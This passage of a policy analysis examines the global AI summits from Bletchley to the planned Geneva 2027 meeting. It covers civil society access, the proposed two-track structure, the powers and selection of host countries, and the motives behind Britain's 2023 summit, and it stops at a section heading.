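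On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, a group of non-profit organisations and trade unions criticised the guest list in an open letter to Sunak. Open Rights Group, Connected by Data and the Trades Union Congress coordinated the letter, according to the law firm Allen & Overy's *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*. One contributor to *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a collection of expert views from the British defence and security institute RUSI, complained that the government had arranged preparatory events with two learned societies (the Royal Society and the British Academy), the trade association techUK and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute. Unions, human rights groups and children's organisations could expect only two online events, one of them on the social network X, the contributor wrote. The contributor pointed out that such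 groups had taken part in the US Senate's AI forum and helped draft the EU's AI Act.

The UK government described the summit as "broad and inclusive" and cited the same preparatory events as evidence that it had consulted widely. The chair's summary recorded that participants discussed threats to democracy, human rights and equality, and disagreed about which risks to prioritize.

The guest list supports both sides to some degree. It included several organisations that had criticised AI companies for years, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, so Britain had not simply kept critics away. But the 46 academic and civil society names include no trade union or children's charity, while the list has 40 companies and industry bodies. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) accurately referred to a "select group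 of civil society". The absence of unions was easier to excuse at a summit on biological weapons and loss of control than it would have been at one on workplace AI.

Civil society groups could attend the New Delhi summit, which drew hundreds of thousands of people, so the complaint was more about their status than their admission. Executives had a roundtable with government leaders. Chatham House noted concerns that the summit sidelined civil society, and that some groups planned to attend fringe events instead. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* called for organisers at Geneva to involve these groups in designing the agenda, and not to relegate them to "last-day slots in off-center rooms". India could point to its 2025 public consultation and the high attendance, but neither gave civil society a place in the meetings that Brookings wanted opened up.

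Brookings also asked for financial and practical support for those who need it most, because Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities and some participants will need visas. An invitation is of little use to a campaigner from Nairobi who can't pay for a hotel or whose visa arrives late, and the same may be true of officials from the poorest governments.

Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* explained that organisers have so far combined an invitation-only roundtable, held in April 2026, with an open call for written submissions. Anyone could send a submission, but the people at the roundtable could respond to one another. Fully open attendance would not guarantee a fair hearing either. At a summit run by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, almost half of the previous year's speakers came from technology companies, according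 to Brookings.

### The proposal for two tracks

Velasco and colleagues suggested in February 2025 that the summits have two tracks. In Track 1, a core group of governments would address questions about advanced AI, such as cross-border risks and compatible regulation. The leading AI companies would join them, possibly as observers. In Track 2, a much larger group of countries would discuss how AI could serve the public interest. In July 2026, a partly new team led by Velasco renewed the case, arguing that growing public engagement should not come at the expense of sustained work on frontier AI.

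The memo suggests four criteria for membership of the core group: a country's AI capabilities, its jurisdiction over leading developers, its concentration of expert talent, and its existing or developing regulation. Other criteria could be added, and the group would review them periodically. On this basis, the memo names 15 countries and the EU as potential members. All 16 were at the Bletchley summit, but 13 other countries that attended would be left out.

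| Region | Suggested core members | At Bletchley but outside the core |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | EU, France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, United Kingdom | Ireland, Switzerland, Ukraine |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | Indonesia, Philippines |
| North America | Canada, United States | None |
| Middle East | United Arab Emirates | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
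| Africa | None | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Latin America | None | Brazil, Chile |

The proposed 16-place core group would drop every African and Latin American participant and give six places to the EU and five of its member states. It would still be broader than the group that met on the second day at Bletchley, because it adds China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the UAE. China and India would gain standing under the proposal.

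The criteria do not fully explain the list. Spain presumably qualifies through its regulation, since the EU's AI Act applies there, but the Act also applies in Ireland, which is not on the list. Kenya is not on the list either, although it belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Elsewhere the memo mentions geographical diversity as a factor to consider in choosing participants, but it is not one of the four criteria.

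The core countries would set the agenda for advanced AI and choose future summit hosts from among themselves, and their steering committee could propose guests for the second track. Under those rules, Switzerland could not have bid for the Geneva summit unless the core group had first admitted it.

The memo gives several reasons for accepting the exclusions. Advanced AI involves only a handful of companies and a few governments with authority over them, and these are the parties that have to change their behaviour. A small group of them can reach a specific agreement, while 100 delegations may agree only on general principles. Countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly, so a second universal forum would duplicate work and stretch their officials further. The open track would give them a place in the series, and a country could later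 qualify for the core if its AI sector or regulation developed.

The memo also anticipates the main objection, that the series would look like "a small club of rich countries" deciding for everyone else. That description is mostly fair, although India would be a member. Governments outside the core could discuss AI's benefits for health or farming, but the executives and officials who decide how to test a frontier model and when to release it would meet elsewhere. For a government without a frontier company, a voice would be most useful in those meetings.

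The more the core group achieves, the stronger outsiders' claim to a say in it. If the group persuades developers to adopt common tests, those tests will affect users in Lagos and São Paulo, who may speak languages in which the models behave less safely. A defender of the proposal could answer that outsiders would lose little because nothing the group agreed would bind anyone, but this defence also undermines the case for having a core group.

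It is also unclear whether a smaller group would achieve more. Chatham House thinks crowding was one of the New Delhi summit's main faults, arguing that the membership had become "bloated" since 2023 and that safety now had to compete for attention with promises to spread AI faster. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* similarly reports that India broadened the discussion, but that many of its priorities ended up in working groups and voluntary initiatives without strong political commitments.

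The early summits partly support this view. The most specific agreements, on testing at Bletchley and on companies' safety frameworks at Seoul, came from relatively small meetings. But the political climate changed as the guest lists grew. By 2026, as Chatham House itself noted, the United States was trying to remove restrictions on AI development and had declined to back the International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment that Britain had commissioned at Bletchley. China and the United States were also competing more bitterly. A meeting of 16 that included both would have run into the same disagreement. Crowding probably explains New Delhi's diffuse agenda better than it explains the leading powers' refusal to commit themselves.

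Chatham House's remedy also differs from the two-track plan, though both favour smaller meetings. Chatham House wants "consensus-building states" such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland to champion proposals developed by experts and regional groups. Brazil and Switzerland are two of the 13 countries that the Oxford-led list leaves out. Chatham House values them for their ability to broker between camps, which a test of AI capability does not measure. It also warned that small meetings could reproduce the power inequalities that have held back AI governance.

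A core group could admit the missing regions without growing much. The EU would already represent 27 countries in it. A seat for the African Union, which became a G20 member in 2023, would represent 55 states, and Brazil or Chile could hold a rotating seat for Latin America. These two seats would expand the group from 16 to 18, making it only slightly harder to manage. It would be harder for African governments to agree on a common position on frontier AI, which they would have to do before their representative could argue for it.

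## What a host controls, and how hosts are chosen

The host of an AI summit picks the date, chooses the guests, names the event, sets the agenda, writes the first draft of the declaration and stages the meeting. The host makes these decisions because the summits have no permanent staff to make them, not because any treaty gives it the power.

### The host's six powers

The date matters because AI companies keep releasing models between summits. Less than seven months passed between the Bletchley and Seoul summits, then nearly nine before Paris and twelve before New Delhi. Geneva will follow after sixteen. After Paris, Henry de Zoete, who led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit, argued in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Spring Newsletter* that companies now released new models quarterly and that governments needed a summit every six months. A longer gap gives small foreign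 ministries more time to prepare, but a developer may have replaced a model by the time they raise a worry about it.

The host chooses the summit's name, which helps other governments decide whom to send. Britain's "AI Safety Summit" clearly suited a science or security minister, while India's "AI Impact Summit" could interest a minister of agriculture. Reporters can also judge the result against the name, so a host has reason to pick a name it can live up to.

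A host that invites 28 governments can keep to one subject, but one that invites 100 needs an agenda that gives most of them a reason to come. France used its agenda to promote ideas it already had. Anne Bouverot, who headed the Paris summit, wanted it to launch a €500 million fund for public interest AI, a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries, and a World AI Organisation that would define binding standards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) traces all three to the recommendations of a French national commission. The Paris statement included a platform for public interest AI, but the summit created no body with binding powers.

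The writer of the first draft has an advantage because any sentence that nobody challenges stays in. A government that dislikes a sentence must notice it, propose other words and find allies before the deadline. European officials had about a month to do this before the New Delhi summit. On 15 January 2026 the Council of the EU circulated the Commission's plan to discuss a declaration, *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), for a meeting a week later. By 13 February member states had the version for endorsement, the Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026).

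The draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February left blanks for the endorsing countries and otherwise differs from the final declaration only in small corrections of spelling and grammar. India had organised the summit around three "sutras", which Carnegie India (2026) lists as people, planet and progress, and seven "chakras", or pillars. The declaration kept both words and opens with a Sanskrit motto about the welfare of all. The United States, China and Russia endorsed it.

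The host chooses the venue, the order of speakers, which sessions are closed and when the public sees the result. France presented its summit as the AI equivalent of the annual UN climate conferences, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, and President Emmanuel Macron used it to set out a "third way" between American and Chinese leadership. In New Delhi, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced a "huge consensus" on the declaration but declined to say what was in it, Arab News reported. Before the public could read the declaration, it heard that there were more than 70 signatories and that Vaishnaw hoped to pass 80.

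### Why governments let one of their number run the meeting

Scholars of negotiation usually call the government or official in charge the chair. Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, asks why governments that guard their authority so closely would hand control of the procedure to a chair at all. His answer is that talks without one tend to fail in three ways:

- Agenda failure. The parties raise too many subjects, or keep changing them, and never settle down to bargain. A chair can cut the list and put it in order.
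- Negotiation failure. Each party hides what it would really accept, because admitting it would weaken its hand. They can then miss a deal that all of them would have taken.
- Representation failure. A group of governments can't conduct talks with outsiders as a group, so it needs someone to speak for it.

The second problem explains why a chair spends so much time in private meetings. Suppose one government would accept a sentence on testing AI models if the text also promised access to computing power, and another would accept that promise in return for the sentence on testing. Neither wants to concede first. A chair who has learned this from both in confidence can write a draft with both sentences, so neither government has to admit that it gave way.

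This work gives the chair two advantages over the other parties. The chair learns their real limits, and it controls the procedure, including the order of business, the form of the meetings and whether the parties work from rival proposals or a single text. Tallberg expects chairs to use both advantages for themselves as well as for the group. If several deals would satisfy everybody, the chair can steer the talks towards the one it prefers.

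Tallberg tested the theory on the European Union, whose member states take turns holding the presidency for six months. *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union* examines six negotiations from 1999 to 2002. He chose cases in which the presiding government's position was far from the middle, because its influence on the result would be easier to see, and asked whether each negotiation would have produced the same agreement with another government in the chair. Most earlier writers doubted that a government could do much for itself through the presidency, which a former head of the Council's legal service had described as a responsibility without power. Tallberg concluded that presiding governments did shift outcomes in their own favour.

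The theory needs some adjustment to fit AI summits. An EU presidency must follow many rules, but it can rely on a permanent secretariat that knows both the subject and the procedure. An AI summit's host has more freedom but must supply its own expertise. Velasco and colleagues observe that the first hosts had expertise in advanced AI safety and that later ones may have less. Outsiders are already offering to help. Partnership on AI, a coalition that includes AI companies, planned regular calls from spring 2026 to prepare recommendations for the Swiss. This is useful to a host short of specialists, but it also gives the coalition an early chance to influence the agenda.

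Another school of thought, which Tallberg treats as a rival to his own, expects chairs to refrain from pursuing their own interests because everyone thinks a chair should be neutral. The expectation of neutrality seems weak at the AI summits. Velasco and colleagues found that each summit's focus largely followed the host's national priorities, and hosts have made little effort to hide this.

### What a host can't control

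Tallberg argues that a chair has the least room to shape the outcome when every party must agree, because few texts satisfy everyone, and more room under majority voting. The AI summits use neither rule. A host can publish its declaration with whichever governments will sign, so it has to choose between a stronger text with fewer signatories and a weaker one with more. The United States and Britain did not sign France's statement, but both signed India's, as did China.

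India seems to have given up some of its preferred wording to get those signatures, even though it wrote the first draft. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, reports that an "AI Safety Commons" in India's original proposal became a "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations, and that "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, does not appear in the declaration. The analysis attributes the changes to external pressure but does not identify the source.

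Blavoukos and Bourantonis, who studied chairs in multilateral negotiations, also found that a chair's influence depends on whether powerful states support its initiatives. For a summit on frontier AI, the most important of these states are the United States and China. If either stays away, the host loses one of the two governments with authority over most of the developers, and both governments know this. France worked for months to secure China's attendance. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, reports that Macron and President Xi Jinping issued a joint declaration in May 2024 confirming that China would take part, and that Bouverot's team went to Beijing that November. A host that has worked this hard to secure a government's attendance is unlikely to surprise it with a draft it would oppose.

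Hosting also takes money and staff. Switzerland expects to spend nearly 6 million Swiss francs on organising the Geneva summit and has assigned several federal departments to it. A rich country can easily afford that, but a poor one might find the money and still struggle to spare the officials, many of whom would also be responsible for following AI policy in other forums.

### From safety to trust

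The clearest sign of agenda power is how much the subject has changed from host to host.

| Summit | Main themes | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | The whole subject |
| Seoul, 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | One of three themes |
| Paris, 2025 | Public interest AI; future of work; innovation and culture; trust in AI; global governance | Part of the "trust" theme, one of five |
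| New Delhi, 2026 | Human capital; social empowerment; trustworthiness; energy efficiency; science; access to AI resources; economic growth and social good | Closest to "trustworthiness", one of seven |
| Geneva, 2027 (planned) | AI for innovation, well-being and social progress; trustworthy and responsible AI | Closest to the second of two priorities |

No published study seems to have measured what share of each summit dealt with severe risks such as biological attacks or loss of control. Counting themes is a crude substitute, because a host can give one theme a session with national leaders in the main hall and another a side room.

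The declarations offer firmer evidence. At Bletchley, governments acknowledged "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI. CEPA found that the Bletchley declaration repeats "risk" and "safety" and describes the threats, while New Delhi's uses neither word. In the copy of the New Delhi declaration published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, the passage on secure and trusted AI takes up about 100 of roughly 900 words. It calls for a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects", but neither the passage nor the rest of the declaration identifies any threats.

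The companies' promises changed in the same direction. The Seoul commitments dealt with severe risks, while one of the two voluntary commitments announced in New Delhi concerned evidence about how people use AI and how it affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

South Korea and Britain added two themes to safety at the Seoul summit, but it still produced the most detailed safety promises of the series. A host can broaden the programme without crowding out safety, as long as it reserves some time for the subject.

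### The dispute over the change

Many people who work on severe AI risks think the summits have lost their purpose. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* credits the Bletchley summit with at least implicitly taking seriously the possibility that the leading companies would build artificial general intelligence, their name for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) counts the summits' move from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact" as part of a wider retreat from checking for catastrophic risks before companies release their models. Scott (2025) wrote in *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* that competition had become the "North Star" for lawmakers by the Paris summit.

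The opposite view is that Bletchley's agenda was too narrow and later hosts corrected it. The day after Bletchley, the University of Oxford (2023) published a comment by an academic who asked "what about the risks we already face?" and warned governments not to use frontier AI as an excuse to leave well-established harms unregulated. eTrade for all called the Paris summit a success that ended Bletchley's focus on risk and turned the debate towards innovation and the public good.

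For many governments in the Global South, the correction was mainly about development. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) examines African national AI strategies and finds that they treat AI first as an economic opportunity and generally put risk second. Nigeria connects AI to its ambition of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be a hub for the continent. Where the strategies discuss safety, they focus on near-term risks. A government with these plans worries more about missing out on AI than about a rogue model. Vaishnaw addressed this concern when he said, as reported in The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), that every government had accepted the goal of spreading AI resources to everyone in society.

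The correction argument is a good reason to add subjects but a poor one to stop discussing severe risks. A rogue model or an AI-assisted epidemic would harm Nigeria too, and few other forums brought the American and Chinese governments together with the developers to discuss such dangers. The people who complained in 2023 about neglected harms did not get what they wanted either, since the New Delhi declaration leaves out bias, fraud and discrimination as well as biological weapons. The governments that wanted access to AI gained most from the change, at least on paper, while the concerns of both groups worried about harm received less attention.

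We can judge how much of this was the hosts' doing by asking, as Tallberg does, what another host would have produced. France clearly chose to broaden the programme. Its working group on international governance met for seven months before the Paris summit, so it must have started before Donald Trump's election in November 2024. India's seven themes also match its own development goals.

The disappearance of risk as a topic is harder to attribute to the hosts. The G7 leaders, under Canada's chairmanship in 2025, also said much less about danger than they had before. Lawfare noted that their statement left out deepfake fraud and AI-assisted biological threats and focused on energy and adoption. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025, and the United States replaced its institute with a new body later that year. India had to drop the word "safety" from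 the name of one of its proposals. A British or Canadian host in 2026 would probably have run a narrower programme than India's, but it would have faced the same American government and might well have ended up with a similarly cautious text.

### How a country becomes host

There is no set rule for choosing hosts. At the Bletchley meeting, governments lined up South Korea and France as the next two. India co-chaired the Paris summit and then hosted the next one, as Dennis and colleagues had guessed it might a month before Paris. The UAE will likewise co-chair the Geneva summit in 2027 and host in 2028. Co-chairing has become an informal route to hosting, though Switzerland became a host without it.

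Switzerland's case shows how informal the process is. In 2025, its government came out in favour of hosting a 2027 summit, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) and the broadcaster's related coverage. President Guy Parmelin confirmed it in New Delhi the following February. Swiss and Emirati accounts of the decisions mention no rival candidates and no vote. Other countries may have enquired privately, but this evidence suggests that Switzerland offered to host and others accepted, rather than that Geneva won a contest.

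An official Emirati report carried by Sharjah 24 presented the UAE's two consecutive roles as a sign of international trust in its approach to AI. That may be true, but with no competing candidates, election or published decision, there is no way to tell how many governments were asked or what they thought.

In practice, the summits have still alternated between Europe and Asia, going from Britain to South Korea, France, India, Switzerland and the UAE. No country in Africa or the Americas has hosted one.

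Tallberg describes three common ways of choosing a chair, and each affects how much freedom the chair has. Under rotation, governments tolerate some self-interest from the chair because they will get their own turn. When they elect a chair, they have less reason to be generous, so they pick someone with moderate or weak views and watch more closely. An international official in the chair favours no single country but tends to promote the organisation's own ideals. The AI summits have none of these checks. Most governments can't count on a future turn, and they didn't vote for the present host. They can refuse to attend or sign, but by then the host has made most of its choices.

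### Geneva in 2027 and the UAE in 2028

The Swiss government set out its plans in August 2026, with the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities: AI as a driver of innovation, well-being and social progress, and the conditions for developing and using it reliably and responsibly. "Trust" also replaced "safety" in the name of India's proposed commons. The word can cover clear labels on chatbots as easily as tests for dangerous abilities, so the motto is little guide to how much time severe risks will get.

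Fabiola Gianotti, the government's delegate, is in overall charge of the summit. She will help define its strategy and themes, recruit senior participants from Switzerland and abroad, and promote any initiatives that come out of it. The department for the environment, transport, energy and communications leads the preparations, working with the foreign affairs and economic departments and other offices. Gianotti ran CERN, a large scientific organisation with many member governments, for two terms. This gave her something close to the technical and procedural knowledge that Tallberg thinks a chair needs, though her field is particle physics, not AI.

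Switzerland also plans to accept sponsorship, but the government has said that sponsors must have no influence over the strategy, the official agenda or the political results. This rule is sensible because the most likely sponsors may include the companies under discussion. It will be easier to judge once the organisers publish the names of the sponsors and speakers.

Switzerland's aims are not entirely settled. In New Delhi, Parmelin stressed international law and common rules. By the summer, according to a La Télé headline, Switzerland was advocating minimal AI governance at the summit. A government can hold both views if it wants only a few common rules. Still, a delegation seeking strict new standards in Geneva will probably find the host unenthusiastic.

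The UAE has said less about 2028. Omar Sultan Al Olama, its minister for AI, has spoken of dialogue between different perspectives, and the official report includes promises to help developing nations build capacity and to balance rapid innovation with ethical and regulatory frameworks. As co-chair in Geneva, the UAE will be able to see how the Swiss handle the drafts and the guest list well before it hosts.

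### Proposals for a fairer and steadier system

Velasco and colleagues considered four ways to choose hosts. A fixed rotation, as in the G7, is predictable but can select a country that isn't ready. Bidding, as for the UN climate conferences, finds hosts with money and commitment, but it favours rich countries and can cause quarrels. Rotation between regions spreads the work more widely, at the risk of uneven quality. Joint hosting lets two countries share the costs, but they may disagree and stop all progress.

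They recommended that the summit move from region to region where feasible. Within each region, only members of the core group of leading AI countries could bid to host, and the core group would choose the host two years in advance.

Switzerland is not on the core list that Velasco and colleagues suggest, so it could not have bid under their rule. Every other host so far is on the list, as is the UAE, so the rule would have changed only one result. Yet they also say that the choice of host should favour neutral venues, because these make it easier for the major AI powers to attend, and few countries have a better claim to neutrality than Switzerland. Tallberg's theory also supports a neutral host, since governments that elect a chair should prefer one without extreme views on the subject.

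Regional rotation has a worse problem, which is that some regions would have no eligible bidder. The memo gives Africa as an example of a region that might take a turn, but no African or Latin American country is on the core list. In the Middle East, the UAE would be the only eligible bidder. The core group could admit new members, but the simplest fix would be to let any country bid and leave the vote to the core group. The leading AI powers could still reject a host they didn't trust, but Kenya or Brazil could at least submit a bid.

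Dennis and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the memo, proposed instead that each summit have two hosts, one a leading AI state and the other not. They thought a host might need to have frontier companies in its territory but saw that this would exclude most countries. Geneva comes fairly close to this two-host arrangement, with Switzerland in the lead and the UAE, a member of the suggested core, alongside. But the UAE is not a leading AI power in the way the United States and China are, and neither of those has offered to host.

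Choosing hosts well would not stop each one from starting afresh. Velasco and colleagues therefore want the previous, current and next hosts to plan together as a troika, as in the G20. They also borrow from the EU, where three successive presidencies agree on a shared 18-month programme. The core countries would maintain a multi-year roadmap and set the agenda on advanced AI, while the host would decide the broader programme on AI in the public interest. Hosts would lose some of the power that makes hosting attractive, and a large country could dominate the other two in the troika.

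The last proposal is a small, permanent secretariat. Velasco and colleagues compare three versions. A light one, like the G7's, leaves nearly everything to the host and loses knowledge each time the host changes. A fully independent one would keep the best records and could track old promises, but it would need funding and long negotiations, and the choice of where to house it could cause distrust. The OECD, for instance, has the staff for the job, but China is not a member. Velasco and colleagues prefer the middle version, in which a few permanent staff work with a team appointed by each host. The permanent staff can grow if the summits do.

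The memo's timetable called for governments to name the next three hosts and begin setting up a secretariat within six months. By February 2026, a year after Paris, they had named hosts up to 2028, but little else has happened. In a July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues report that the summits still rely on informal arrangements, host-driven agendas and an improvised secretariat, and argue that this limits their long-term effect on policy. They again call for a more durable secretariat, two tracks, coordinated agendas and technical meetings between summits.

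Of these, the three-host group would be the easiest to start. A secretariat needs money and a home, and a core group needs governments to agree on who belongs in it. India, Switzerland and the UAE could begin planning together as soon as all three wanted to, though Switzerland and the UAE would each have to give up some control over the summit it had volunteered to run.

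## What host governments want for their own countries

Governments that pay for a summit expect some of the benefit to stay at home. Strategic positioning means using a summit to improve a country's standing, investment, technology or alliances, whether or not AI policy changes. Hosts have pursued four aims of this kind:

- Standing. Other governments, companies and voters come to think of the country as one that matters in AI.
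- Investment. Companies and funds put money into the country, usually into data centres, offices or start-ups.
- Sovereign AI. The country comes to depend less on foreign suppliers, and a summit gives its own developers an audience of foreign ministers and buyers.
- The role of go-between. Larger powers that distrust each other both deal with the host, which can carry proposals between them and ask each for favours.

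A president could open a summit in front of the world's press, announce a new data centre, launch a national chatbot and seat American and Chinese ministers at the same table, and every frontier developer could still release its models on the dates and with the safeguards it had already planned. The host would have achieved all four aims without gaining any voice in AI policy. A host that acts as a go-between comes closest to having a voice, but even it may spend the summit passing on other people's views.

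Positioning can still help a government to be heard, because executives return calls from countries they respect. But a government trying to persuade a company to build a data centre has a reason not to ask it for anything awkward.

### Britain's first plan for a summit

*AI in the UK* (2018), a report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, warned that Britain might become a "passive observer" of AI and recommended a global summit in London by the end of 2019. At the summit, governments, companies, academics and civil society would agree a common framework for ethical AI "on as equal a footing as possible".

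The committee reached this idea by asking what Britain could realistically do. It called vague talk of the country "leading" in AI "unrealistic and unhelpful", given how much the United States and China were spending. Microsoft had told it that China and India each produced 300,000 computer science graduates in a year when Britain produced 7,000. But the committee also saw a gap, because it thought the American government was uninterested and a few companies were too dominant there for a debate among equals, while China showed little wish to limit its own use of the technology. Britain had universities, law firms, the BBC and long experience of diplomacy, which would help it convene others.

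This is good evidence that British politicians saw hosting as an appealing role for a medium-sized country well before the government took up the severe risks of AI. The committee considered superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane". It also wanted to steer countries away from an AI arms race. But it was a parliamentary committee, so we can't infer from its reasoning why a different prime minister held a summit on a different subject in 2023.

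### Brexit and the warnings of 2023

Leaving the European Union gave British ministers another reason to seek an international role in AI policy. Ritchie and colleagues quote Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible for digital policy, who wrote in 2021 that Brexit offered "a fresh opportunity to set the global path for digital regulation". The government's AI strategy that year promised to make Britain "a global AI superpower". Ministers wanted to show that Britain could now move faster and regulate more lightly than the EU.

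In early 2023 they still saw AI mainly as a source of growth. Their position changed within about three months:

- In March, the government published a white paper that treated existential risk as a matter of high impact but low probability. It judged specific rules for the large models behind chatbots "premature". That month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest.
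- In April, the government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million. One of its purposes was to give Britain "sovereign capabilities" in large models.
- On 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street.
- On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same three executives signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a British pioneer of the field who had just left Google so that he could speak freely.
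- In June, Sunak announced the summit and turned the taskforce towards safety.

Accounts of the Downing Street meeting differ on who did the persuading. In TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), two people with knowledge of the meeting describe a polite conversation about economic opportunities, which Sunak interrupted to ask about the risks. He surprised his visitors, invited them to the summit and got each to agree to let British officials test new models before release. Ritchie and colleagues, relying on an earlier news report, write that the executives argued that Britain could lead an international summit.

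Both versions could be true, because Sunak may have raised the risks and the executives may have suggested a summit in reply. In TIME's version, Sunak asked why the three men had signed the declaration that mentioned pandemics and nuclear war, but that declaration came out six days after the meeting. He may have seen it in advance, or the sources may have merged two conversations. If the companies did propose the summit, they helped choose the forum where governments would discuss them.

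The joint statement issued that day, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), is evidence of both concern about risk and a desire for international standing. Sunak and the executives discussed dangers including "existential threats", and Sunak described Britain in the statement as "well placed to lead the international discussion".

Sunak (2023) combined the two again on 12 June. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, he told technology companies that he wanted to make Britain "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. He began with economic growth, one of his five priorities for government, and then set out a three-part plan for safe AI, covering research at home, the summit and better public services. He said all of it was part of making Britain "the best country in the world for tech". He also said the pioneers of AI were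 warning of "the most extreme risks of all". He seems to have seen no conflict between reducing those risks and attracting business, and before the summit he had little need to choose between them.

### The AI safety field joins the government

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems reliable and under human control. The field was small in 2023, when several people from or close to it took up posts in or around the British government.

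Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, became chair of the taskforce in June. He had signed the letter calling for a pause and had written in the Financial Times that the companies should slow their race to build "god-like AI". Yoshua Bengio joined Hogarth's advisory board, where officials got to know him, and they later asked him to chair the International AI Safety Report. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who ran the Alignment Research Center, also joined the taskforce. In October, Jade Leung left OpenAI to become chief technology officer of the new AI Safety Institute. *Jade Leung* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that she took a big pay cut.

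Matt Clifford, who led the summit negotiations, came from the investment world, where he ran Entrepreneur First, a firm that helps people start technology companies. According to TIME, he had helped design the taskforce that spring. A week after the summit, he explained to MPs why Britain had acted so quickly, calling 2023 "the calm before the storm" in evidence published in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train. Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much, and no one, including the companies, could predict what those models would be able to do.

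Judging by his figures, Britain may also have turned from building models to testing them for a less noble reason, which is that it could not afford to build the next generation. At those prices, the taskforce's £100 million, or about $127 million, would have paid for two models like GPT-4 but only about a fifth of the cheapest next-generation model. It could pay for a very good team of testers, so a government that cared only about prestige might have made the same choice.

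Some critics thought the safety field had too much influence. Byline Times (2023) reported that Christiano had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, his employer at the time. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy then, was by 2023 advising Christiano's research centre, one of the government's partners for the summit. The department in charge did not respond when Byline Times asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

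These questions about conflicts of interest are reasonable, but the government had few other places to look for staff because hardly anyone outside the companies had studied frontier models closely. Emran Mian, the senior official who appeared with Clifford, told the MPs that officials had relied on a few technical organisations, some of them very small. He had worried that nobody would want to work for the government and was "pleasantly surprised" by those who came.

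The field's influence helps explain why the Bletchley summit dealt with biological weapons and loss of control rather than the ethics the Lords had in mind. It explains less about why Britain wanted to be the host, because Hogarth joined after the government had announced the summit and Leung joined only weeks before it took place. The main history of these events also comes from inside the field, as Ritchie and his co-authors work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which has organised a conference with Britain's institute.

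### What Britain gained

The government immediately told the UK Parliament that the summit had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety". Gill (2023), writing for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, was less enthusiastic in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*. Gill thought the results were at the upper end of what anyone could have expected two weeks earlier. But other governments had "humoured as much as embraced" British hopes of leadership, and the United States had announced its own safety institute and a major executive order in the same week.

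Gill also saw that Britain's more flexible post-Brexit alternative to EU rules would have less practical influence because Britain had left the larger market. Voters were unlikely to notice the summit. Sunak lost a general election eight months later, so he had little time to use any standing the country had gained.

The longest-lasting gain was probably expertise. Britain kept its institute, and in 2026 Anthropic gave it early access to Claude Mythos, a model the company thought too dangerous to release. CEPA reports that no other non-American body received that access, and that within a week the institute published a warning about the model's ability to hack into critical infrastructure. In this case, standing helped produce something close to a voice, although it took more than two years of technical work.

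Investment is harder to connect to Bletchley. OpenAI chose London for its first foreign office in June 2023, after the summit was announced but before it took place. Three years later, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were "all expanding or opening offices here" (Kendall, in *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*). But London already had DeepMind's staff and several strong universities nearby, so the companies had other reasons to come. American technology firms made their largest group of pledges to Britain during President Trump's state visit in September 2025, when they promised £31 billion.

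Britain's public funding for computing was less certain than it sounded. In his June 2023 speech, Sunak said the country was already investing £900 million in computing, most of it for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. The Labour government that replaced his shelved the £800 million machine in August 2024, arguing that the previous government had never set the money aside. In June 2025, it promised up to £750 million for a new version.

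### A home for regulation without a law

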